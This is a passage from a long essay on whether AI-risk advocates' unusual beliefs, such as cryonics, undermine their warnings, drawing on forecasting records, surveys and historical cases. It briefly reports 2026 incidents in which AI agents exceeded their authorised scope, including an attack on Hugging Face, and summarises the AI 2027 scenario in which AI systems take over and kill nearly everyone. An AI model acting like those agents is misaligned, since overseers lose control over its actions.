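One commenter replied that human thought has compartments, as warships do, to limit the spread of damage. He cited a biochemist who had argued that evolution could not have produced the machinery of cells. The commenter wrote that the biochemist would have avoided this gross professional error if he had kept his faith apart from his work. Another commenter pointed out that compartments are a bad idea on a ship where leaks are common and nobody repairs them as long as only one compartment floods.

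This dispute matters to the critics' inference because a person's odd belief is a better guide to her other beliefs if she has made them all consistent. According to a definition of compartmentalisation on LessWrong, a person may judge very well in one area and terribly in others. Newton and Pauling may have been like that. A rationalist who succeeds in making her beliefs consistent has no such compartments, which means a basic mistake can affect her opinion of AI. Correcting the mistake can also change that opinion, so a critic who persuaded her that she had misjudged cryonics might reasonably ask her to reconsider AI.

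Goetz (2009), in *Reason as memetic immune disorder*, explains why consistency can be dangerous. The writer A. J. Jacobs tried for a year to obey every commandment in the Bible and found many of them impossible, illegal or embarrassing. Most Americans who call the Bible the word of God are hardly troubled by this, but people who convert as adults tend to be more zealous than those raised in a religion. In a passage that a reader copied into LessWrong's *Memetic Immune System*, Goetz suggests that every culture has dangerous ideas, along with illogical blind spots that stop people from acting on them. Someone who reasons away the blind spots may be left with only the dangerous ideas.

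*Buckets and memetic immune disorders* points out that if you believe P and convince yourself that P implies Q, you have to believe Q, even if P was a bad idea from the start. A consistent person with one false premise may therefore have a long list of false beliefs. Her critics will see ten mistakes where she has made one, though that one may do as much harm as ten. LessWrong's entry *Taking Ideas Seriously* warns that the habit of taking ideas seriously may leave people open to convincing but wrong arguments if they lack the skill to judge them.

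### Picking up beliefs from other people

People also hold the same odd beliefs because they know each other. In a review of Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever* in his newsletter, Programmable Mutter, the political scientist Henry Farrell describes longtermists, rationalists and believers in the singularity as one loose community centred on the San Francisco Bay Area. Its members argue constantly, online and at gatherings, and their ideas have blended. He traces the mixture to analytic philosophy and science fiction, particularly the novelist Vernor Vinge, who suggested that machines cleverer than us would build still cleverer ones.

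Someone who joined this community at 20 to learn how to give to charity might have met cryonics, the simulation argument and the fear of AI within a few months. She may have accepted cryonics a little as children absorb their parents' religion. Her belief is some evidence of the company she keeps, but it is weaker evidence of how she reasons than it would be for Hanson or Yudkowsky, who were writing about such things before the forum existed. A second odd belief from the same source adds little, because a listener who knew where she got the first could have guessed it. Her warning about AI may come from that source too, so it also deserves less weight than one she had worked out for herself.

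Communities can reward strange opinions as well as spread them. Cegłowski thinks that among people who worry about AI, the more outlandish an idea is, the more credit someone gets for following the argument all the way to it. Alexander suggested something related in *Intellectual Hipsters and Meta-Contrarianism* (2010). A child knows that death is bad. A clever adult can show off by noticing that death has benefits, such as making room for the young, and an even cleverer one can show off by returning to the child's opinion. He thought LessWrong's readers, who were unusually willing to call death bad, had reached that last stage.

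If Alexander is right, vanity may help explain why cryonics appeals to the forum's readers. He had no measurements to support the idea, and he added that nobody can tell whether a claim is true from how people use it to show off. He agreed with the readers about death. The surveys also give some reason to doubt that the rewards for showing off are very strong, since many readers disliked the forum's interest in cryonics and most respondents thought the procedure would probably fail.

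### The Zizians

The Zizians are a frightening example of what can happen when people follow strange arguments together. According to New Humanist, the group never had more than about a dozen members, who gathered around a blogger called Ziz on the edge of the rationalist community. By the time of the article, police or reporters had connected the group to at least seven deaths, including those of a US Border Patrol agent, an elderly landlord and one member's parents. Most of the cases were still open, and these connections do not establish guilt.

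Ziz and her friends had a reputation at rationalist gatherings for taking thought experiments literally. She appears to have regarded eating meat as close to murder, and she expected a superintelligent AI to agree and to punish people for it. The group later lived on boats and in trailers, short of money and cut off from nearly everyone else. The journalist Io Dodds, who describes herself as close to the rationalist movement, says that most people have a "little alarm" that goes off when a series of logical steps leads somewhere monstrous. New Humanist suggests that some Zizians had learned to ignore theirs. Karnofsky made a similar, more general point in 2014, writing that some violent fanaticism looks like sequence thinking gone wrong.

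The case shows that this habit of mind can contribute to terrible acts when isolation and a strong personality reinforce it, but not how often that happens. The 2016 LessWrong survey alone had 2,565 respondents, and a dozen people would be less than half a per cent of them. Nobody seems to have compared rationalists' rate of violence with that of other people of similar age and background, which is what it would take to learn whether they are unusually prone to it. The members also influenced each other, so they are closer to one case than to twelve. Their beliefs about AI also differed from the ones at issue here, since an engineer who fears that companies will lose control of their systems is not relying on the idea that a machine will avenge the animals.

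### A hundred people who agree

The advocates can double-count as well. When a hundred people at a conference say that AI could cause a catastrophe, the audience may treat their opinions as a hundred independent judgments. Suppose that each person's warning, taken alone, is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and that a listener starts out 2 per cent sure of the claim. If ten people reached the conclusion separately, the odds double ten times, and he should end up about 95 per cent sure. If nine of them are repeating the tenth, the odds double only once, and he should be about 4 per cent sure.

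Members of a community are rarely that dependent, because many of them have read the arguments and could have rejected them. But people who reject them often leave or never join. Suppose a thousand people read Yudkowsky's essays, and a tenth of them would be convinced whether or not the essays were sound. The agreement of those hundred readers would not be evidence that the essays were sound. To learn anything from their agreement, the listener would need to know how many careful readers were not convinced.

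For numerical estimates there is a simple formula. If n people each make an estimate, and the correlation between any two people's errors is r, then averaging all the estimates is only as accurate as averaging this many independent ones:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

A hundred people whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 provide about as much evidence as 9 independent people. At a correlation of 0.5, they provide about as much as 2. Adding more people of the same kind soon stops helping, since at a correlation of 0.1 even a million provide no more evidence than ten independent people. Nobody has measured the correlation for LessWrong. Its readers' estimates of the chance of catastrophe vary widely, so they are not all repeating one number, but they could still share a mistake that raises all their estimates.

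Agreement among critics can be double counted too. Ten columnists who call the fear of AI a religion may all have taken the comparison from Cegłowski, and a hundred engineers who see no danger may have had the same training and the same employer. If a listener holds cryonics against one rationalist and then finds that ninety-nine of her friends believe in it too, he should count it as one possible mistake shared by a hundred people if they all got the idea from the same essays.

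In the worked example, Paul's warning raised the probability so much because he had reached his conclusion independently of Ruth. An advocate trying to persuade a doubtful listener therefore gains more from one person who reached the same conclusion by another route than from many signatures collected among friends.

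## What forecasting records show about the same people

If Ruth has made predictions whose outcomes are now known, listeners can use them to test her reliability directly instead of judging her by her views on cryonics. Her critics and defenders can check those predictions without first agreeing about cryonics. Some of the people who warn about AI have been making public predictions about technology for more than 20 years.

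### Garfinkel's six examples

In April 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay that treated extinction by AI as virtually certain and told readers the best they could hope for was to "die with dignity". Two months later Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, replied with *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). He argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of anyone else who is clever and has thought about the subject for a long time. Garfinkel still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at a few per cent, which he considered extremely high.

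Two of his six examples are predictions that clearly failed. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology that could build things atom by atom would arrive by 2010. He thought people were virtually certain to misuse it and that it could destroy the planet. In 2001 he expected the small institute he had helped found, later called MIRI, to build an AI more capable than people, probably around 2008 or 2010.

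A third example comes from Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined a small team using a few deep insights and modest computers to write a program that could then improve itself and soon transform the world. Hanson thought computing power and data would matter more, and the progress of the following decade needed enormous amounts of both. But Garfinkel adds that Hanson had praised Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by a method that now looks like a dead end.

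Garfinkel's other three criticisms are more open to dispute. He thinks Yudkowsky treated the early arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive when they had large gaps, and relied too heavily on theorems about consistent preferences, which later critics said imply little about how AI systems will behave. He also says Yudkowsky has never publicly taken his own failures into account, but readers who accept the disputed arguments won't see them as failures.

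### What a false alarm should cost

Yudkowsky's nanotechnology prediction is better evidence about his judgement of AI than his belief in cryonics is, because it was the same kind of claim as the ones he makes about AI. He said that a new technology would probably bring disaster within about ten years, and it didn't.

In the worked example, reliable thinkers give a false warning 2 per cent of the time and unreliable ones 10 per cent. If the listener learns that Ruth once gave a false warning about some other technology, the odds that she is reliable fall by a factor of five, and his trust in her falls from 50 to 17 per cent. Her warning about AI then raises his probability from 2 per cent to about 4, instead of to 10.6. The false warning, unlike her belief in cryonics, is a known error, and it lowers his trust in her slightly more than that belief did.

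Reliable thinkers give a true warning 60 per cent of the time and unreliable ones 10 per cent, so one early warning that came true would multiply the odds that she is reliable by six, slightly more than cancelling the false alarm. A listener who hears only about her failures will therefore trust her too little.

Garfinkel headed his list "some cherry-picked examples" and said that a fuller survey would surely look better for Yudkowsky. He also thought there was about a 50 per cent chance that he would want to correct something in the post. When he shared it on LessWrong, a reader asked why he would publish something he knew to be misleading. In a footnote, Garfinkel argued that cherry-picking is normally bad but may be fair when readers already greatly admire someone who often mentions his own successes.

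Garfinkel's six examples of failed predictions are enough to refute the belief, held by some of Yudkowsky's admirers, that he has an exceptional gift for forecasting technology. They can't show whether he forecasts better or worse than other people who have thought about AI for as long, because a critic could find six failures in the record of someone who got 80 of 100 predictions right or someone who got 40 right. Garfinkel later conceded that he had written down the first examples that came to mind and had not properly supported his conclusion about how much weight to give Yudkowsky.

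### Replies to Garfinkel

Some readers thought it absurd to hold Yudkowsky's opinions at 20 against him in his forties. He had disowned his early work and described the 2001 date as "only a guess". His disowned predictions are still part of his record, but it matters whether he has changed the habits that produced them. Garfinkel had looked for an explanation by Yudkowsky of what his failures had taught him and found none. Readers pointed to a dialogue in which Yudkowsky mocks his teenage forecasts and says he had not yet learned to attach probabilities to such things. This is some evidence that he had learned from them, although by then he was almost certain of a new disaster.

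Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, thought a mixed record was "the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground, because people without embarrassing predictions have mostly made no big claims. He accepted that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, and suggested scaling down Yudkowsky's confidence but still giving his general view of the problem a good deal of weight. Ngo thought effective altruists' strong move towards Yudkowsky's position over ten years was better evidence than anything on Garfinkel's list. But people can move towards a view because its author is persuasive, so their agreement is not independent evidence for it.

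The argument then turned to how people use such a thinker. Ngo said that doubling or halving one of Yudkowsky's probabilities would seldom change a funding decision, so what matters is whether he has identified the right considerations. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, replied that the exact figure can matter enormously. Work to prevent a deadly pandemic protects humanity's future only if AI doesn't end it first. If doom from AI is 99.99 per cent likely, that work loses nearly all of its long-term value, whereas at 50 per cent it loses half. Ngo answered that anyone who adopts Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger should also adopt his low opinion of what more money for AI safety could achieve, because the two views are connected.

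Ngo is right that a person who finds important questions early deserves a hearing even if he often gets the answers wrong. But the public mostly wants to know how likely the catastrophe is, and Yudkowsky's record gives little reason to accept his near-certainty that it will happen.

### Zombies, boxes and pigs

The blogger omnizoid, a former admirer of Yudkowsky, went further in *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong* (2023). The essay repeats some of Garfinkel's examples but is mostly about philosophy. Omnizoid says that Yudkowsky sounds convincing on subjects omnizoid knows nothing about, such as quantum physics, but is nearly always wrong on subjects omnizoid does know. He concludes that readers should expect Yudkowsky to be wrong on the unfamiliar subjects too. This is the same inference that others draw from side beliefs such as cryonics, except that it starts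 from errors about consciousness.

His best case concerns philosophical zombies, which Yudkowsky wanted to use as an anchor. Yudkowsky had argued that anyone who thinks zombies are possible must also think that consciousness has no effect on the physical world. Chalmers commented under the post that he accepts the possibility of zombies but not that view of consciousness. Yudkowsky answered that the first view logically implies the second. He may be right, but he had attributed to his opponents a position that the best known of them rejects.

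The animal example is nearly as damaging. Yudkowsky was almost certain that pigs have no conscious experience, because they can't reflect on themselves. When someone mentioned the many experts who disagree, he described what he expected their evidence to look like, and omnizoid took this as an admission that he had not read it. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, defended Yudkowsky on the other topics but thought he was probably wrong about this one.

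Third, the essay criticizes Yudkowsky's theory of rational choice, which tells people to choose as if they were deciding for everyone who reasons as they do. In a thought experiment by the philosopher William MacAskill, you choose between two boxes. The right box costs $100. The left is free, but a predictor who is almost never wrong put a bomb in it if she expected you to choose the right. You can see the bomb. The theory still recommends the left box, since people who reason that way hardly ever find a bomb there. Omnizoid considers this crazy, but several LessWrong readers accept it, and Yudkowsky's co-author Soares has defended the theory in a leading philosophy journal.

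Omnizoid reasons like an auditor who finds mistakes in every account she can check and so distrusts the rest. But an auditor can check accounts against receipts, and Omnizoid is judging Yudkowsky on questions that philosophers still dispute, such as whether philosophical zombies are possible. In the discussion under *Contra Yudkowsky on Epistemic Conduct for Author Criticism* (2023), one commenter said that on each issue Yudkowsky had taken one side of an existing division among experts. That is a fair answer on zombies, but a weaker one on whether pigs are conscious, since most scientists who have expressed an opinion think that all mammals are.

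The essay is more convincing about Yudkowsky's overconfidence than about his errors. Misstating an opponent's position and dismissing research without reading it are faults whichever side is right. One LessWrong commenter listed the subjects on which Yudkowsky seems to think he knows better than the experts, including nutrition, economics, virology and cryonics, and asked how likely such a person was to be overestimating himself. Very few people know better than the specialists in a dozen fields, so the question is reasonable even if he is right in some of them.

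Yudkowsky began his reply by disputing a critic whom omnizoid had quoted on how efficiently the brain uses energy. He then defended his argument about zombies. He argued that a zombie's behaviour by definition has all the same causes as a person's, so the consciousness it lacks can't be among the reasons people talk about consciousness. He said he had meant that philosophers are confused about what the thought experiment shows, not that they openly accept this view. Omnizoid pointed out that the original post had used the name of that view as the standard term for what believers in zombies think.

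Yudkowsky declined to answer the rest in detail. He said omnizoid had broken a basic rule, which is to refute a person's arguments before attacking the person. Commenters later noted that Yudkowsky had broken this rule himself in an old post about the biologist Stephen Jay Gould. Some defended the rule because more people read the beginning of an essay than the end. Others thought it did not apply, since omnizoid's essay was about whether to trust Yudkowsky and so had to discuss him.

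Despite the title, omnizoid called AI a genuine risk and thought Yudkowsky had probably done more good than harm by raising the alarm. He distinguished innovators, who have original ideas that are often wrong, from systematisers, who are reliably right about many subjects, and thought readers had mistaken Yudkowsky for a systematiser. Ngo had made almost the same distinction in Yudkowsky's defence.

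### Covid, Bitcoin and FTX

People also judge the rationalists and effective altruists as a group. In *Losing Faith In Contrarianism*, omnizoid writes that a series of unusual claims by bloggers each seemed wrong once he had read the replies. These included Hanson's claim that medicine does little for health and the economist Bryan Caplan's claim that education teaches little. One commenter answered that the community was still worth listening to because of its predictions about AI, cryptocurrency and Covid, writing that "when they're right, they're right big-time". Somebody else replied that contrarianism was not why people had been right about those things.

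Covid is probably the community's clearest success. In February 2020, writers on LessWrong were telling readers to stock up and prepare while many newspapers were still comparing the virus with flu. They were ahead of most journalists and politicians, but they weren't ahead of epidemiologists, several of whom had raised the alarm in January. The episode shows that they took a specialist warning seriously sooner than others did, which is a useful skill but a different one from spotting a danger that specialists have missed.

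Cryptocurrency is a more doubtful success. Members of the forum discussed Bitcoin in 2011, when a coin cost about a dollar, and some argued that even a tiny chance of a huge rise made it worth buying. In 2018, Scott Alexander treated the episode mostly as a failure, because few of the forum's readers had acted on a good argument they heard early. The argument relied on only a very small probability of a large rise, so the rise is weak evidence that anyone forecast it.

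The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the most famous effective altruist in business and one of the movement's largest donors, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. The economist Tyler Cowen pointed out on Marginal Revolution that the people closest to the exchange's charitable fund specialised in threats to humanity's existence but had failed to foresee the threat to the fund itself. This made him more sceptical of their ability to predict larger dangers.

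His criticism is partly right. *Time* reported in 2023 that former colleagues had warned some of the movement's leaders about Bankman-Fried years before, so part of the failure was not listening. But professional investors with far more access to the company's accounts missed the fraud too, and noticing that a generous friend is a criminal takes different abilities from judging what a technology will do.

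These examples don't produce a score, because the result depends on which predictions are counted. An admirer who counts Covid, Bitcoin and the rise of AI gets three out of three, while a critic who counts nanotechnology, FTX and the wrong dates for superhuman AI gets zero. Neither has said how they chose their predictions or how many they left out. People also tend to remember dramatic events better than forecasts of disasters that never happened. A reader of the essay on contrarianism pointed out a bias in the other direction, since correct contrarian ideas stop looking contrarian once most people accept them. For example, few people are now surprised to hear that many small psychology studies are unreliable.

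The remedy is to choose the questions before anyone knows the answers, ask people on both sides for probabilities, and score every reply. The scorekeeper then can't pick the examples, and forecasters can't later claim they meant something else.

### A tournament on the end of the world

The Forecasting Research Institute came close to doing this with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and disease. They answered questions about the next few years and the rest of the century, and argued with one another in teams.

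The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent. For an AI catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity, their estimates were about 2 and 12 per cent. Months of discussion barely brought the two groups' estimates closer, even though participants could earn money for persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts.

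Critics of the AI warnings often cite these results because the superforecasters had proved their skill and were less worried than the experts. But the superforecasters' records came mostly from questions about politics and economics that resolve within a year or two, and nobody had shown that their skill extends to new technologies or to events 80 years away. The experts' views were also open to question, because people who choose to study a danger tend to think it is serious, and a number of the experts had ties to effective altruism.

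By 2025 enough of the short-term questions had answers for the institute to score them. Overall the two groups were about equally accurate, but both had badly underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. On four tests of AI ability, the superforecasters had on average given about a 10 per cent chance to what happened, and the experts about 25 per cent. One question was when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. An AI did so in July 2025, whereas the typical superforecaster had predicted 2035 and the typical expert 2030.

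The institute also compared the participants' accuracy on near-term questions with their estimates of the risk from AI, and found no clear relation between the two. This is the closest available test of the critics' third premise on the target claim itself, and it supports neither side. The participants who feared AI most should have done worse on the near-term questions if their fear came mainly from poor judgement, and better if it came from seeing the future more clearly.

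The tournament did not collect participants' views on cryonics or the simulation hypothesis, so it can't show whether people who hold those beliefs forecast badly. Most of its experts were also far less worried than Yudkowsky, and a modest difference in skill could easily go undetected with only a few dozen people answering a few dozen short-term questions.

Experts seem to have kept underestimating AI. The institute has since regularly surveyed specialists and superforecasters, and its report *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) says recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Someone who deferred to the typical expert on the speed of AI would therefore have been wrong in the same direction for several years. They would have done better to listen to the people they were inclined to think eccentric,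 at least if those people did not overestimate progress by as much.

### Grading AI 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* with Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander and two others, and the group later graded its predictions. *AI 2027* describes, month by month, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and quickly become far more capable than people. In one of its two endings, the AI systems kill nearly everyone. Kokotajlo and Lifland are among the best-known people warning about AI, and both belong to the circles that critics find strange.

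In early 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the part of the story set in 2025 with what had happened. They estimated, very roughly, that progress on what they could measure had run at 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that rate, an event two years away in the story would be about three years away in reality. They judged that most of their descriptive predictions were on schedule.

This is a respectable result for a detailed forecast, but the error was in the direction critics would expect. The *AI 2027* forecasters thought AI would improve faster than it did, whereas the tournament's participants thought it would improve more slowly. Lifland and Kokotajlo also scored their own forecast, and some of their descriptive predictions were loose enough to be read generously, so an outsider should check the scores. Anyone can do this because they published their numbers in advance, which would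 not have been possible with a general feeling that AI was going to be big.

The sceptics' predictions should be examined too. In his letter to Pinker, Alexander reviews several years of Pinker's remarks about OpenAI's GPT language models. In 2022 Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the technology, showed that GPT-3 could fail at sums as simple as adding one trophy to two. Alexander predicted that larger models would fix such failures, and Pinker doubted it. In 2023 Pinker noted that AI systems could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and wrote "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Later models solved the sums and much harder problems.

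Alexander collected these remarks during a quarrel, after he knew how things had turned out, and he helped to write *AI 2027*. His list is as selective as Garfinkel's, though Garfinkel labelled his as selective and Alexander did not. It shows that an eminent critic with conventional opinions underestimated AI several times, but not that critics in general forecast worse than the people they criticise. Pinker also has a distinguished record in psychology despite his odd remarks about AI, as Pauling had in chemistry despite his about vitamin C.

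### Being right about speed

The rapid progress of AI is better evidence for some of the advocates' claims than for others, though they often treat it as proof that they were right. Suppose a sceptic in 2020 thought there was a 20 per cent chance of AI that outdoes people at most intellectual work this century, and a 10 per cent chance that such AI, if built, would cause a catastrophe. His estimate of the danger was 2 per cent. If the progress since then persuades him that such AI is 80 per cent likely, his estimate rises to 8 per cent, even though he hasn't changed his mind about whether people could control it.

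A forecaster can predict how fast AI will improve by studying computing power, data and past results. Predicting whether people will keep control of it also requires knowing what aims the systems will acquire, how well safeguards will work, and how companies and governments will behave. A good record of predicting AI progress is some evidence of general competence and an accurate picture of the technology, but it is not a record of predicting whether people will keep control. The part of *AI 2027* that Lifland and Kokotajlo graded contains no catastrophe, so even perfect marks would not have tested the story's ending.

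If AI improves faster than most experts expected, researchers and governments have less time to prepare to control it, so the sceptic might reasonably raise his 10 per cent as well. How much he should raise it depends on whether the extra time would have helped.

Some early evidence on whether AI can be controlled came in 2026, when AI agents exceeded the scope their developers had authorised in several incidents, including the July attack on Hugging Face. Advocates read these incidents as early cases of the loss of control they had predicted, while sceptics read them as security failures that ordinary engineering can fix. A vague prediction that something will go wrong is hard to disprove, so advocates would have a stronger claim to success if they had said beforehand how often such incidents would happen and how serious they would be. Sceptics would also have a stronger claim if they had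 made forecasts this specific.

Forecasts of extinction are also hard to score. Nobody would be left to confirm a correct one, and each year without extinction is only slight evidence against a forecast that it will happen some time this century. Someone who gives a 90 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2030 risks her reputation more than someone who gives no date. In 1999 Yudkowsky named a year, which is why critics can still hold the forecast against him.

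## Odd beliefs without fear of AI, and fear of AI without odd beliefs

Yudkowsky's forecasting record matters to the public only to the extent that the case for worrying about AI depends on him and people like him. The critics' fifth premise is that it does. One way to test this premise is to look for people who hold the side beliefs but don't fear AI, and people who fear AI but don't hold the side beliefs. Both are easy to find among public figures.

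### Cryonics customers who oppose a pause

Robin Hanson has arranged to have himself frozen, and he is also one of Yudkowsky's longest-standing critics on AI. On a podcast that Hanania published as *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, he put the chance that a sudden leap in AI ends the world below 1 per cent. His main reason was that, historically, most innovations have changed one industry or region a little, and no single venture has ever grown so fast that it took over the world before anyone could react. He also said that a company is already a superintelligence of sorts, since it can do far more than any one person and can improve itself, yet companies grow slowly and hold each other in check.

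Hanson also said that small groups with an unlikely-sounding view work out detailed arguments and a vocabulary of their own, and then resent outsiders who only ask whether the idea makes sense at all. He compared them with people who think the September 11 attacks were an inside job. Cegłowski said much the same about the visitors in robes but, unlike Hanson, was not paying for cryonics. Hanson does expect artificial minds to rule the Earth eventually and to want different things from us, but he doesn't expect this to happen suddenly.

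Max More co-founded the Extropians and ran the cryonics organisation Alcor for most of the 2010s. He has written against both predictions of AI doom and a pause in AI development, and proposed a "proactionary principle" that puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a technology. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, another Alcor member, thinks people will merge with AI by about 2045. In 2023 he declined to sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause, saying its criterion was too vague to be practical. The investor Peter Thiel, who has also signed up for cryonics, funded Yudkowsky's institute early on. But according to newspaper reports, he suggested in lectures in San Francisco in 2025 that the Antichrist would be someone like Yudkowsky, who wants to stop science.

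Ben Goertzel, who has worked for decades on building AI with general intelligence, also uses the critics' argument. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, calls the effective altruists' beliefs "unpleasantly weird". But he also co-edited *Evidence for Psi*, a collection of papers reporting experimental support for psychic powers, which most scientists would find at least as strange as effective altruists' beliefs about the far future.

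### Hinton, Bengio and Russell

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the work on neural networks that made today's AI possible. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and in late 2024 he put the chance that it would wipe out humanity within 30 years at 10 to 20 per cent. Bengio became alarmed in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, and said he had previously thought the danger too distant to worry about. LeCun thinks the fear of an AI takeover is absurd. Stuart Russell, co-author of the most widely used AI textbook, had already written a book about the dangers of AI in 2019.

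None of the three who are worried has publicly endorsed cryonics or the simulation hypothesis, as far as anyone has reported. This doesn't show that they reject both, because few interviewers ask computer scientists about cryonics. They may also hold other odd beliefs. Hinton has said that current AI systems have subjective experiences, which many people would find stranger than giving cryonics a 10 per cent chance of working.

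The table sorts some of these people by their public statements. It includes Elon Musk because he told a conference in 2016 that the odds were billions to one against our living in an unsimulated world, and he has warned about AI for more than a decade while building it.

| | Warn that AI could cause a catastrophe | Think the fear is exaggerated, or oppose slowing AI down |
|---|---|---|
| Have backed cryonics or the simulation hypothesis | Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Musk | Hanson, More, Kurzweil, Thiel |
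| Have not, as far as anyone has reported | Hinton, Bengio, Russell | LeCun, Newport, Cegłowski |

These categories are rough, because fear of AI and support for slowing it down are separate opinions, and someone can hold either without the other. Michael Vassar, who was president of Yudkowsky's institute around 2010, told the podcaster Liron Shapira that he puts the chance of doom by 2050 in the tens of per cent. He also called the people campaigning for a pause "bad people".

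A critic who ignores or discounts Yudkowsky's views on AI because of his odd side beliefs must treat Hanson's views the same way, even though Hanson's argument from history is one of the better reasons for calm. Ignoring everyone with such beliefs still leaves Hinton, Bengio and Russell disagreeing with LeCun, Newport and Cegłowski, and asking about cryonics can't settle that disagreement.

The side beliefs could still count more heavily against one side than the other. If 30 per cent of the people who warn about AI and 10 per cent of those who dismiss the danger had signed up for cryonics, the listener would have to discount three times as large a share of the warnings as of the dismissals. Nobody has measured the real percentages, and they can't be estimated from thirteen people chosen because they are famous. The LessWrong surveys, in which cryonics and fear of AI both became more common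 with involvement in the forum, suggest that the imbalance is real. But this would leave the critic with only a claim about proportions, which is much weaker than the claim that the people who fear AI are the people who want to be frozen.

### Why the first advocates are odd

People differ in how much it bothers them to believe something that nearly everybody rejects. Those it bothers least will be among the first to accept any unpopular claim, true or false, and will usually have accepted several.

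In a hypothetical country of a million adults, 20,000 are nonconformists. Among them, 10 per cent accept a strange new claim if it is true and 5 per cent if it is false. The other 980,000 adults are much more cautious and also better judges. Only 0.02 per cent of them accept a strange new claim if it is true, and 0.005 per cent if it is false.

| | Nonconformists who accept it | Other people who accept it | Nonconformists' share |
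|---|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | 2,000 | 196 | 91% |
| The claim is false | 1,000 | 49 | 95% |

If the claim is true, 91% of its early advocates are nonconformists, and if it is false, 95% are. Learning that an advocate is a nonconformist should therefore multiply the odds that the claim is true by 0.91 ÷ 0.95 = 0.96, which is almost no change. Learning that she belongs to the population's cautious majority should multiply them by about 1.9.

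This is a better defence of the claim than of its advocates. In this country, a nonconformist is twice as likely to accept the claim if it is true than if it is false, and a cautious person is four times as likely, so a nonconformist's acceptance is weaker evidence. Learning about a nonconformist's other beliefs makes little difference only because anyone who understood how early movements recruit would have expected them. Ruth's listener first gave her an even chance of being reliable and was then surprised by the cryonics. If she had been warning about AI in 2005, when hardly anyone else was, he should have given her a lower chance at the start and been less surprised.

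Alan Turing, who did as much as anyone to found computer science, said in a 1951 lecture that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. A year earlier, in the paper that proposed what we now call the Turing test, he had written that "the statistical evidence, at least for telepathy, is overwhelming". He was relying on published experiments that had also impressed other scientists, and later investigators found that one of the main researchers had manipulated his data. A reader in 1951 who dismissed his opinion of computers because of Turing's belief in telepathy would have ignored one of the best-informed people on the subject.

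### Benjamin Lay and John Snow

Benjamin Lay, a Quaker who had seen slavery at its worst in Barbados, was one of the first people in the American colonies to demand its complete abolition. In 1738 he went to a large Quaker meeting in New Jersey with a bladder of red berry juice hidden in a hollowed-out book. He stabbed the book with a sword, splashing the slave owners with what looked like blood, and the Quakers disowned him.

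Benjamin Lay, who opposed slavery, also lived in a cave outside Philadelphia, ate no meat, made his own clothes to avoid materials that required killing animals, refused sugar because slaves had grown it, and opposed the death penalty. According to an early biographer, he once tried to fast for 40 days, as Jesus had, and nearly died. A respectable Philadelphian who judged the case against slavery by the people making it would have found plenty to object to in Lay. In 1758, the year before Lay died, Philadelphia's Quakers decided to discipline members who bought or sold slaves.

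People remember Lay because his cause won. Joshua Himes, a Boston minister, belonged to the next century's anti-slavery movement and opened his chapel to reformers of every sort. He also became the chief publicist for William Miller, a farmer who had calculated from the Bible that Christ would return by 1844. Thousands believed Miller, and some gave away their property. The same sort of person can be an early supporter of a great moral cause and of a failed prophecy, as Himes was, so knowing his character wouldn't have helped anyone judge which of the two was right.

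The warning about AI is a prediction, not a moral demand like abolition, so a better comparison is someone who spotted a physical danger early. The London doctor John Snow argued in 1849 that cholera spread through contaminated water, when most of his colleagues blamed foul air. As a young man he had become a vegetarian and a teetotaller, and he distilled his drinking water, which Victorian London considered faddish. This may have helped him, since someone who worries about the purity of water is likely to suspect it of causing disease. But his colleagues didn't need to trust his temperament, because he published maps and death counts that anyone could check.

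### When ordinary experts come round

Snow died in 1858 without having convinced most of the profession. William Farr, the government's leading medical statistician, had favoured the foul-air theory, but by 1866, when cholera returned to the East End, his own figures had persuaded him that the water company was responsible. A critic can fairly say that eccentrics believe true claims first, and then the evidence convinces people who had no special liking for the idea. Miller's prophecy never won over anyone like Farr in this way.

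The test is sound, because cautious people in the imaginary country told true claims from false ones better than nonconformists did. It takes patience, since Farr needed about 17 years to accept Snow's theory. It can also mislead, since experts sometimes adopt a bad idea together, as many did with eugenics. Converts are most convincing if they understand the subject, once held the opposite opinion and can say what changed their minds.

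Bengio meets all three conditions, and Hinton nearly does. Hinton had long assumed that computers would need to become more like brains to get cleverer. He said he changed his mind when he realised that digital systems can instantly copy what they have learned to one another, which brains can't do. That argument may be right or wrong, but it doesn't depend on cryonics. Still, two converts don't show what the whole profession thinks, and LeCun, who has the same expertise and shared the Turing Award with them, has not come to share their fear.

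### Surveys of AI researchers

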